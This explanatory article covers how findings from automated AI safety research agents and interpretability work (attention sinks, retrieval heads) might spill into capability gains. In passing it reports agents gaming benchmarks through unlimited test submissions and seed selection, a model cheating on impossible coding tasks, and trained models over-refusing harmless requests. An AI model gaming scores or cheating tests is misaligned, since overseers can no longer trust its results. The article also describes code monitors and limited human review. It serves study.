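# Capability-relevant discoveries made by automated safety research agents

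## What safety research agents do and when a finding counts as capability-relevant

A safety research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and analyses AI safety experiments with little human direction. It usually works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A typical experiment trains a language model in a new way and measures whether it behaves better. Some findings are capability-relevant, meaning they could also make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train or run. The agents' owner has to decide whether to publish such a finding, keep it quiet or build it into the next model.

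### One research cycle

Automated research began outside safety. AIDE treats machine-learning engineering as a search over candidate programs, and AlphaEvolve combines a language model's proposals with evolutionary search and automatic scoring. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on automated safety training, places Anthropic's automated alignment researchers (AARs) in the same line of research. AARs work on safety problems by generating ideas, running experiments and analyzing the results.

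*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes one such cycle in enough detail to follow each step. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on a single failure, such as deception or sycophancy (giving way to a user who is wrong).

The agent first reads a survey of earlier methods, compiled by four other agents, and a leaderboard of everything the team has tried so far. It then searches the web and ranks a few candidate methods. Before running any experiments, it writes up its top choice as a short paper that describes the idea, the training objective, the data and the settings. A monitoring model then checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. After approval, the agent trains the target model, a small open one, for about 30 minutes on one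 graphics processor.

A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. It also applies a capability gate, which rejects any method that clearly lowers the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The agent posts its score, paper and code to a forum shared with four other agents working on the same problem, then starts again. It repeats this cycle for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising. The researchers withhold one more benchmark from the agents to check whether improvements generalise.

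In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI systems follow a procedure people designed, from research automation, in which the systems also supply the ideas. The August agents mostly do research automation, though people still chose the ten failures, the benchmarks and the rules. That division of labour may last a while. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people are still central to creating benchmarks, especially to coming up with ideas. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that a starting idea from an experienced researcher did not help agents that already had benchmarks to improve on.

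### The same tools for a different aim

Alignment research tries to change what a model is inclined to do, while capability research tries to extend what it can do, but the two use largely the same methods. Researchers in both fields fine-tune models, training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. They build reward models, which score answers so that training can favour the good ones. They select data, discarding examples that teach little or teach the wrong thing. They also study a model's internals, the patterns of numbers inside it that accompany a given answer. A method for spotting mislabelled examples may work as well on labels about correct code as on labels about honesty.

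Safety and capability research can overlap even in their test tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the well-known alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weaker model stands in for people who supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The three tasks were picking the better of two chat replies, telling correct mathematical solutions from wrong ones, and doing the same for computer code. A company that wants a better chatbot or coding model needs automatic judges for these same tasks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, also began as alignment work and became a standard method for making commercial chatbots.

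### Three kinds of capability-relevant finding

Capability-relevant findings come in three kinds: training methods, efficiency gains and elicitation methods.

One of the April agents proposed a training method that starts with two passes over the half of the examples that the weak model had labelled most confidently, followed by three more passes over all the examples at half the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). The aim is for the model to learn the reliable pattern before it trains on the noisier labels. Anyone with a large, messy data set on any subject could try this method.

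An efficiency gain achieves the same result with less data, computing power or money. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data to improve the alignment of an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. About 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The saving is in alignment training, and the experiment provides no evidence that so few examples would improve mathematics or coding. It could still matter for capability, because a company can use the freed computing time for something else.

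An elicitation method gets a model to show an ability it already has. Another April agent gave a strong model the same comparison in several wordings, with the two candidate answers in both orders, and used the variation in its responses to estimate when its judgments were reliable. That step gave the model no new ability. The agent then combined those judgments with the weak model's labels and trained on the result, so this finding is also a training method. Many other findings will also fit more than one category.

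All three examples are capability-relevant in principle, because one can see how a capability team might use them. Claiming that they work at frontier scale, in models as large and well trained as the best of the day, would be much stronger. The April agents found the elicitation method on models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system, the method improved performance by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the model's judgements badly, because they tried only a one-token choice between A and B. But they also observe that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they are given.

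The August methods transferred better, and their safety gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger than the originals. However, these results measure safety rather than capability. The capability gate only rejected methods that lowered capability, and neither study reports a method that raised general capability in a frontier model.

### Spillover and the two feedback loops

A capability externality is an increase in general capability that safety research causes as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) used the idea in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, an early guide for safety researchers. They warned that naïve attempts to advance safety can backfire, and proposed aiming for a better balance between safety and general capability.

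Spillover is the use of a safety finding to raise capability, by the company that made it or by others. Unlike an externality, which can happen without anyone intending it, spillover requires someone to use the finding. Safetywashing, which differs from both, means presenting capability progress as safety progress. Differential progress means that safety advances faster relative to capability than it otherwise would. By that standard, a finding that raises capability can still be worthwhile if it improves safety enough. Hobbhahn's version of this is to keep defence ahead by using each breakthrough to build protections before using it to push capability further.

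The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, more capable AI systems speed up work on making AI more capable, and in the safety loop, safe access to more capable systems speeds up work on handling such systems safely. He is most scared of scenarios where the capability loop takes off while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and few. Safety research agents are an attempt to start the safety loop before that happens.

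A spillover occurs when output from the safety loop is used in the capability loop, so that computing time and agent hours a company had set aside for safety help build a stronger model. Safety researchers can still use the finding, and may benefit if the stronger model is also a better safety researcher, but the spillover does harm by speeding up capability work relative to safety work.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) models the capability loop with one equation, dC/dt = kC, where C is the research ability of the AI system and k sets how strongly that ability feeds its own growth, so C grows exponentially. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives four months as the current doubling time for AI capabilities. If C doubles at that pace and one finding borrowed from safety research immediately raises it by 5%, every later level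 of ability arrives 4 × log₂(1.05) ≈ 0.28 months early, or eight to nine days. One such finding makes little difference in this model, but ten, if their effects multiplied, would bring later levels forward by nearly three months. This calculation is an illustration and not a forecast, because the 5% is arbitrary and Lermen's equation leaves out slow experiments, scarce hardware and diminishing returns.

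Carlsmith is fairly unconcerned about safety research also advancing capabilities. He argues that companies already invest so much in frontier capability that safety-minded work adds relatively little, and that a real safety benefit easily outweighs this effect. His argument is persuasive for a human team that publishes a few papers a year, but less so for agents inside a frontier company, which may produce thousands of findings that the capability team can easily access.

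### What automation changes

Human safety researchers could always find something useful for capability by accident, but agents produce many more results, which creates more chances for this to happen. Chen and colleagues counted 1,601 methods across their runs. They paid about $4 an hour in model fees for each agent, compared with $150 an hour for human researchers. A team of five agents scored roughly 150 methods per problem in at most 48 hours, or about one every twenty minutes.

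Every post to the agents' forum includes its code, so an agent can extend another's method before any person has read about it. The monitoring model approves each method before it runs, but it checks for cheating and gaps in the write-up, not for capability relevance. Having a person read each post first might make the agents less effective. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a trial on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1% of the safety gap instead of 23.3%, though the researchers ran each condition only once and call the result suggestive.

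Human scientists mostly publish what worked, as Wen and colleagues point out, while agents log every failed idea and dead-end setting by default. Wen and colleagues value these logs as training data for later agents and as a way to help other researchers avoid the same failures. A capability team could use them in the same way, and an outsider who obtained them would learn much more than they would from a published paper.

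Agents soon produce more raw text than people can read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, would write about a trillion tokens a day, roughly ten thousand times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. He says the April study used thousands of agents, but it ran nine in each condition, so safety research has not been on that scale. Whole companies do run agents on that scale. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research cite Anthropic's own figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. They estimate that humans review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity.

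That percentage describes the monitoring of all kinds of agent work for harmful behaviour, so it does not measure how many safety findings go unread. Findings are also far shorter than transcripts. At fifteen minutes each, one person could read the 1,601 short papers in about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, which a company could pay for. Rerunning every method to check whether the paper is right would take far more people, and Chen and colleagues introduced the short papers because nobody could do that.

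### Whether automation favours capability work

Lermen argues that automation will not speed up both of Carlsmith's loops equally, which would make spillover more of a worry. A capability researcher trains a model, tests it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats, and an agent can do all of this using the score as a guide. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model will do something harmful when it has the chance, and nobody can safely run that experiment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success and agree on it, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. They argue that alignment has more fuzzy tasks because it has to rely on proxies such as honesty tests, and someone must judge how much a good score on the proxy means. Lermen adds that some alignment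 questions are conceptual, such as what it would mean for a system to be aligned.

Carlsmith accepts part of this. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research is judged by a clear metric, normal science by experiments that test hypotheses, and conceptual research only by thinking and arguing. Much capability work is "number go up" research, but so is some alignment work, since researchers can measure rates of sycophancy or of reward hacking (gaming a score instead of doing the task). Much of the remaining alignment work is normal science, which people have a decent record of judging, and the experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments do.

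Capability metrics are also less reliable than they look. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default. Carlsmith expects such problems to slow capability work too, but with less at stake, since a failed training run wastes time, while researchers might not get a second try after a flawed safety assessment.

The August experiment supports Carlsmith's reply, since the agents made steady progress on ten failures with public benchmarks. But Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability once the remaining failures appear only during days of agent work, because each observation will then require a long run. The reply therefore seems right about the part of alignment that can be scored, but much less well supported for the rest.

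Unfortunately, the safety work that can be scored numerically is also the work that spills over most easily into capabilities. A search over training methods guided by a benchmark score can be used for almost any benchmark. Anthropic has open-sourced the August system, and little in its design is specific to safety apart from the benchmarks, the reading list and the rules that the monitor enforces.

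## What safety research agents have found so far

Much of the public evidence comes from three studies by Anthropic's staff and fellows, published in March, April and August 2026. They contain several methods that a capability team could try. But most of these closely resemble older published methods, and the one reported trial on an ordinary commercial training task showed no clear gain.

### The April weak-to-strong study

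The nine April agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Wen and colleagues scored each method by its performance gap recovered (PGR), where the "student" is the strong model and the "teacher" is the weak one that labels its training data:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when trained on correct labels. In a hypothetical case where the teacher picks the better of two chat replies 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the student gets just under 65% right, and a PGR of 0.97 means just over 79%.

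Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

That comparison makes the agents look better than they were. The two authors only adapted published methods, while the agents could invent their own. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring without limit, so they used test scores to guide their search. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to teach the next generation. Capping submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours. Selecting on test scores probably explains some of the 0.97, but hardly all of such a wide gap.

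The definition of PGR also limits what a high score can mean for capability, since a PGR of 1 means that the student only matches one trained on correct labels. A good method therefore saves the cost of getting those labels. That saving is small for school arithmetic, where software can check the answers, but it could be large for tasks where only an expensive expert can tell which answer is better.

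Some agents bypassed the teacher. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On the coding task, agents wrote tests and ran the code to see which solutions worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team disqualified these entries. But capability teams routinely use both methods. They have a model answer many times and take the majority answer, and they reward code that passes tests. Both methods are already well known, so the agents revealed nothing new. But an entry that fails as safety research can still be capability-relevant, so a company sorting its agents' results has a reason to check the rejected entries too.

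### Learning from unreliable labels

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The highest-scoring method (0.93) uses the student's internal states as well as its answers. EM Posterior and Overlap Density are easier to reuse in other work because they only change the training labels or the choice of examples.

EM Posterior (PGR 0.78) begins with the elicitation step described in the previous section. It gives the untrained strong model each comparison in three wordings and two orders, which produces six margins. Each margin is the model's log-probability of answering A minus its log-probability of answering B. The program then computes four features for every example: the teacher's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they agree with the teacher.

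Next the program fits a model of the teacher's mistakes, known as a noisy channel, which estimates how often the teacher mislabels examples with given features. It needs no correct labels for this, because it looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable. Bayes' rule then combines the two sources of evidence:

P(true label | teacher's label) ∝ P(teacher's label | true label) × P(true label)

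The last term comes from the strong model's margins. Suppose the teacher labels an example A, while the margins give B an 80% chance. If the teacher is right 95% of the time on examples like this one, the corrected label is A with 83% probability. If the teacher is right only 70% of the time, the corrected label is B with 63% probability. If the teacher is right only half the time, its label has no effect, and the corrected label depends only on the strong model's margins.

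The strong model trains on these probabilities. The program then uses the model's improved predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates and correct the labels again. It runs this loop twice. The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, which means alternating between estimating hidden labels and refitting a model to them.

Overlap Density (PGR 0.75) leaves the labels alone and decides which ones to trust. It takes the strong model's embedding of each example, a list of numbers that represents the example's meaning, and computes four scores:

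- whether a simple classifier, trained on the embeddings of other examples, predicts the teacher's label
- whether the example's nearest neighbours carry the same label
- how densely other examples crowd around it
- how close the teacher's confidence was to about 89%, on the theory that near-certainty suggests a shortcut and deep uncertainty suggests noise

The program takes a weighted sum of the standardised scores, keeps the top half of the examples while balancing the two labels, and trains the student only on those. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", although researchers who clean data sets have long used nearest neighbours to spot bad labels.

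Both methods could work for ordinary reward modelling with little change. A reward model usually learns from pairs of replies where a person has marked the better one, and people disagree, get tired and misread things. Neither method depends on whether a small model or a person made the mistakes. The agents' training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, public collections of judgements about chatbot replies, and part of their test data came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which researchers use to compare reward models. The main obstacle is that skilled annotators may be right more often than the strong model, in which case its judgements would add little.

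Capability researchers are pursuing a similar idea. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) describes a way to train models on reasoning problems when the answer key contains errors. The method tracks how often the model gives each answer during training. If an answer that differs from the key keeps becoming more common, the method replaces the key's answer with it. This adds almost no training time.

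Label correction is therefore a training method with an obvious use in capability work. The agents' version probably adds little to what a competent team already has, because statisticians have used expectation-maximisation to estimate raters' error rates since the 1970s. Only the combination of features is new, and the agents tuned it on two small models.

### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

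Wen and colleagues tested whether the methods depended on the chat data by applying two of them to mathematics and code, changing only their settings. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

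The trial on Claude Sonnet 4.0 bears more directly on spillover because it in effect tested whether a safety agent's method improves commercial reward modelling. Wen and colleagues ran it on a data set of preferences about how helpful chat replies are. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. The method did not help because the model's margins on production data were too weak to correct many labels.

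The two accounts of this trial differ on which method it tested. Anthropic's summary says the team tried the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies the method as EM Posterior, which scored 0.78, well below the top score of 0.97. If the technical report is right, the agents' best method has never had a production trial, and the disappointing result is weaker evidence against the April findings than the summary suggests.

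### The August study of ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong training is one problem, measured by one score. In August, Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten problems: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The agents trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

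The researchers scored each method on every benchmark by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of those shares, which drops to zero if even one benchmark score doesn't improve. Training with all 1,601 methods, at about 30 minutes each, would take only around 800 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the tests.

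The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea. However, the human researchers had no chance to revise their designs after submitting them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as support for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

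Using several benchmarks was essential. When one team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on another. A capability team that borrowed a method because of one good score would also risk finding that it doesn't work on other benchmarks.

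The researchers also tested whether agents could work on larger models and on ten failures at once. They gave twelve agents a week with a 32-billion-parameter model and another twelve a week with a 72-billion-parameter one. Each agent had eight H100 processors, so each group of twelve had about 16,000 processor-hours available. The average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger. The highest-scoring submissions did even better, but the researchers rejected them because the models had started to refuse harmless requests.

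The study exists in two versions with the same main figures. The title of the later one, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), drops the word "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures. The later version also says that the methods "largely" preserve capability in places where the original said that they preserve it. The qualification is fair, since instruction-following scores fell for the best method on all ten failures.

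### Training a model to imitate a better version of itself

A method consists of training data and an objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. To find out which mattered more, Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with restrictions on one or both.

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning, unaltered public data | 6.0% |
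| Standard fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Standard fine-tuning plus self-distillation, any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method and data | 26.4% |

Self-distillation, which trains a model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, accounted for most of the difference. It helps when the copy can answer better than the model, for example because it sees the question without the user's mistaken opinion. In the unrestricted run, the winning method improved the copy further with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal states in a chosen direction while it runs. The method steered the copy away from sycophancy, then trained the model to give the copy's answers without being steered itself.

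This training method looks easier to adapt for capability work than anything else the August agents used. If a special prompt or a steering vector temporarily makes a model reason more carefully, the same method could make the improvement permanent. The general idea is not new, since researchers were already training the effects of prompts into models in 2021. The evidence for this version is thin. Each condition was run only once, on one failure and one 2-billion-parameter model, and nobody measured whether the method raises capability.

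### Limiting what fine-tuning makes a model forget

Training a model on a narrow goal tends to damage its other abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It affects anyone who fine-tunes models, so a better remedy would be capability-relevant. Of the 1,601 August methods, 63% included some protection against it, either by penalizing drift from the original model or by mixing in ordinary training data.

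One of the sycophancy agents added another remedy, on-policy distillation, to the team's shared literature survey. In this method, a frozen copy of the original model is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. The student answers a question in which the user presses for a wrong answer, while the teacher is given the same question without the pressure. Training compares the two models' probabilities at each word of the student's answer and pushes the student away from words to which the teacher assigns low probability. Some examples contain no pressure and simply keep the student close to its original behaviour. Because the student learns from its own answers and the teacher is a copy of the original model, training is less likely to disturb unrelated abilities.

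The agent did not discover on-policy distillation. Its note cites work published in 2025 and 2026, including an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. On-policy distillation is useful for capability, but because the technique is already public, a company would gain nothing by keeping the agent's note secret. The case is also the reverse of spillover, since a safety agent took a general training technique and applied it to alignment.

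Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) tackled forgetting with A3, an earlier and more tightly scripted system. It starts from one example of bad behaviour and generates many variations on it, along with harmless requests that look similar. A fine-tuning agent then trains the model repeatedly, adjusting the settings and the mix of safety and ordinary data after each attempt. On the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5, sycophancy on an outside benchmark fell from 68% to 42%. Scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which test knowledge and reasoning, changed by no more than the margin of error.

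Settings that had worked for Qwen cut the MMLU-Pro score of Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this collapse by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary data, but the safety failure rate then fell by only a little over 2%. Mixing in ordinary data is standard practice, so a capability team would learn little from the recipe. The tuning agent would be more useful to them, because it can search for safe settings whatever the new training is meant to teach.

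### Aligning a stronger model with little data

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Chen and colleagues allowed Sonnet 5 to write training data but not to change the training method. It tested more than 50 data sets in around 60 hours. After training on the best one, which had about 2,400 examples, the early version nearly matched the released model.

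The size of the reduction depends on the baseline. The paper compares the 2,400 examples with two published training pipelines for open models, one with roughly 300,000 preference pairs (about 125 times as many) and the other with more than 1.4 million (about 580 times as many). Anthropic's figure of 15,000 times comes from a comparison with its own production procedure, and Anthropic has not explained what it counted. If it counted examples, the production procedure uses at least 30 million.

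Neither ratio is a like-for-like comparison. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already been through some training on alignment-relevant data, so Sonnet 5 did not start from scratch, and the production procedure has to deal with far more than ten failures. The alignment score comes from Petri, the automated audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising against. The researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

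Such savings may also not carry over to capability. A few thousand examples may be enough to change which of its existing behaviours a model tends to show, but teaching it something new usually takes many more. The main August experiments were designed to favour the first kind of change. Chen and colleagues excluded any benchmark on which the untrained model scored below 5%, because a score that low might mean the model lacked an ability. For seven of the ten failures, methods with more training data did not score noticeably better.

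The efficiency gain is real but narrow. The data set would probably be of little use to a capability team. The search procedure is more general, and a company could use it to look for small data sets that improve coding or tool use, though it is not known whether such data sets exist.

### Lessons on running research agents

The studies also contain advice on eliciting more research from the same model. While developing the April system, Wen and colleagues first gave the agents a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, writing a plan, writing code, running a small test, training in full, analysing the results and repeating. The agents did better with no prescribed steps. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, they ran a small experiment to check it before starting a full training run. Under the fixed workflow, they moved on too quickly to do this.

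Writing a large pool of specific ideas in advance made results much worse. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and committing to them used computing time that the agents would otherwise have redirected at the first signs of failure. Giving each agent a different but vague starting direction worked well.

How agents shared results also mattered. Wen and colleagues tried a database with keyword search, a remote search tool, and copying every finding into each agent's workspace. Copying everything worked best, because agents came across useful results they would not have known to search for. In August, the literature survey, like the forum, seemed to help. Without internet access, agents closed 29.4% of the sycophancy gap with a survey prepared in advance and 20.7% without one.

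These lessons are less well supported than the main results. The April lessons come from development logs and were never tested at full scale, and each August condition was run only once. The August system imposes more structure than the April advice would suggest, since it requires a paper, as well as approval before every experiment. These requirements are meant to make the work easier to check, but nobody has measured how much they slow the research.

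Even so, this is the advice a capability team could use most directly, because it concerns the research process and isn't specific to alignment. Teams outside safety already run agents on the same kind of work. *PostTrainBench* (2026) measures how well agents can turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2% across its benchmarks, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own finished models. *Athanor* (2026), published in October, gives agents a few basic operations, such as starting a training job or evaluating a model, and lets them combine these in their own code. This closely resembles the April advice to leave the workflow open, so the lesson may already be widely known among people who build such systems.

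### Agent logs as training data

The agents' logs record failures as well as successes, and may eventually matter more than any single method. *Athanor* points out that published reports on training language models usually give only the final recipe, so such records are scarce in capability work too.

Wen and colleagues did not test how useful their logs are by training an agent on them. The August records look especially suitable for training because each agent's paper predates its score, so they pair a proposed experiment with its outcome, free of hindsight. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to predict which experiments will work, so that researchers can skip the unpromising ones. The forecaster would need pairs like these as training data.

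A forecaster of this kind would make research cheaper, and a better research agent could speed up capability work along with safety work. But 1,601 records is a small data set, and nearly all of them come from half-hour experiments on small models. A forecaster trained on them might not help with a long training run for a frontier model. The case for treating logs as sensitive therefore depends on what much larger collections could do, and there is no public evidence about that yet.

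### Whether a developer has used such a finding for capability

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public case of a frontier developer using a safety agent's discovery to make a model more capable. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because companies rarely publish their full training recipes and a method might pass from one team to another without anyone recording where it came from.

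Companies have started to say more about their use of AI in research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving progress inside AI companies. Accounts like this could report where a method originated if companies tracked it.

The Sonnet 4.0 trial is still the nearest documented attempt. The Opus 4.8 run came closer to succeeding on a production-grade model, but its purpose was alignment, and Anthropic has not said that it used the resulting data set in a released model.

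## How interpretability findings become efficiency and performance gains

Safety research agents have too short a record to show how their findings spread. Interpretability, the study of how a neural network produces its outputs, has a longer record, and some of its findings can be traced into working models. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent and which parts of the network carry out which steps.

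Most of the traceable cases concern attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use earlier text. For each new token, each of the model's many attention heads scores every earlier token for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information stored for those tokens. For a text of n tokens, this takes on the order of n² comparisons. The stored information, called the key-value (KV) cache, also grows with the text. Understanding what the heads do may therefore help researchers find where to save time and memory.

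### Induction heads and the H3 and Hyena architectures

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If "Captain Okafor" has appeared once in a story, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" the next time "Captain" appears.

Researchers working on state space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token, turned this finding into a diagnostic test. These models needed little computation but predicted language less well than attention-based models. The researchers gave the models small artificial tasks that an induction head would solve, and found that they were poor at recalling particular tokens and comparing tokens across a text. H3, an architecture the researchers published that December, adds a component for each of these abilities.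 A 125-million-parameter version that kept two attention layers beat a comparable transformer (the standard attention-based design) by 1.0 points of perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Hybrid models of this kind also generated text 2.4 times faster than transformers.

Hyena followed in 2023 and dropped attention. It matched transformer quality with 20% less training compute on texts of 2,000 tokens, and its core operation ran 100 times faster than optimised attention at 64,000 tokens. The advantage grows with length because Hyena's compute grows as n log n, where n is the number of tokens, while attention's grows as n². At 1,000 tokens, n² is about 100 times larger than n log₂ n, and at a million it is about 50,000 times larger. Real speedups are much smaller because each step takes longer in Hyena.

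Neither architecture became standard, but H3 influenced later models. Mamba, a better-known state space model, adapted its basic block from H3, and Gated DeltaNet was introduced as an improvement on Mamba's successor. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists Gated DeltaNet alongside full attention in Alibaba's Qwen3.8, and a similar mixture in Moonshot's Kimi K3. Both are among the strongest models with public weights. Their designs draw partly on research into induction heads, but also on years of other work on recurrent networks.

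### Attention sinks and streaming

A chatbot that runs for days can't keep its whole KV cache. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that keeping only the most recent tokens makes the model's predictions far worse. With the latest 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a long book was 5,158. With the first four tokens of the book plus the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters much more than their meaning.

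The explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant to a head, its weight has to go somewhere. The first tokens are a convenient place for it because every later token can attend to them. Xiao and colleagues call these tokens attention sinks. Deleting them removes a large term from the sum that normalises the weights, which distorts the remaining weights.

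StreamingLLM keeps the four sink tokens and a rolling window of recent ones. It needs no retraining, stayed stable over 4 million tokens and ran up to 22.2 times faster than recomputing the window for every new token. The model still can't use text that has left the window, so the method makes long conversations more efficient but doesn't extend the model's memory.

The team set out to make deployment cheaper and examined the model's internals to learn why the obvious approach had failed, so the work also isn't a case of spillover from safety research.

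### Retrieval heads and smaller caches

A model needs to retain the middle of a text if the user wants to ask about it. Other researchers had found that only some attention heads, called retrieval heads, fetch relevant details from far back in the text. In *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) used this finding to shrink the cache without losing those details. The potential saving was large because an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model needs at least 137 gigabytes of cache for a million tokens, more than an 80-gigabyte processor can hold.

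To sort the heads, they gave each one an adjustable number α between 0 and 1:

output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × streaming attention

Streaming attention covers only the sink tokens and recent text. The researchers hid ten random passkeys in long documents and trained each head's α to keep the model's internal states close to those of the original model while it recalled the passkeys. A penalty pushed every α towards zero, so only the heads needed for recall kept a high value. Training took 2,000 steps and several hours on eight processors. Heads with an α above a threshold then kept the full cache, and the rest kept only sink and recent tokens.

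In models where every head has its own cache, the method reduced memory use by a factor of up to 2.55 and sped up generation by a factor of up to 2.18. In newer models where heads share a cache, the factors were up to 1.67 and 1.50. There was little loss of accuracy. Combined with storing numbers at lower precision, the method fitted 3.3 million tokens on one processor.

There appears to be no public evidence that a frontier developer adopted DuoAttention. DeepSeek (2026) reports a bigger saving from a different approach, compressing cache entries along the text sequence. At a million tokens, its V4-Pro needs a cache 10% the size of its predecessor's. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models look closer to DuoAttention, since they alternate layers that attend to 128 tokens with layers that attend to the full context. But OpenAI traces that pattern to GPT-3, which predates the work on retrieval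 heads.

### Building the sink into the model

Attention sinks have a better record of adoption. If heads need somewhere to put unwanted attention, a developer can provide it during training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head in those models has a learned number b in the formula for its attention weights, where x is a token's relevance score:

weight of token i = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

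Suppose ten tokens all score 0. Without the extra term, exp(b), each gets 10% of the attention. If exp(b) is 90, each gets 1% and the remaining 90% is assigned to no token. The model card cites the work on attention sinks for this term, which makes it the clearest documented case of a major developer using a finding about internals in its model. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports a similar term in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash.

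It is less clear how much the term helps. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that adding it brought no consistent improvement, and the final design omits it. Some of the model's attention heads still used the first token as a sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests this may be because the term can absorb attention but can't carry information, so gpt-oss may still rely on unusually large internal values at the first token.

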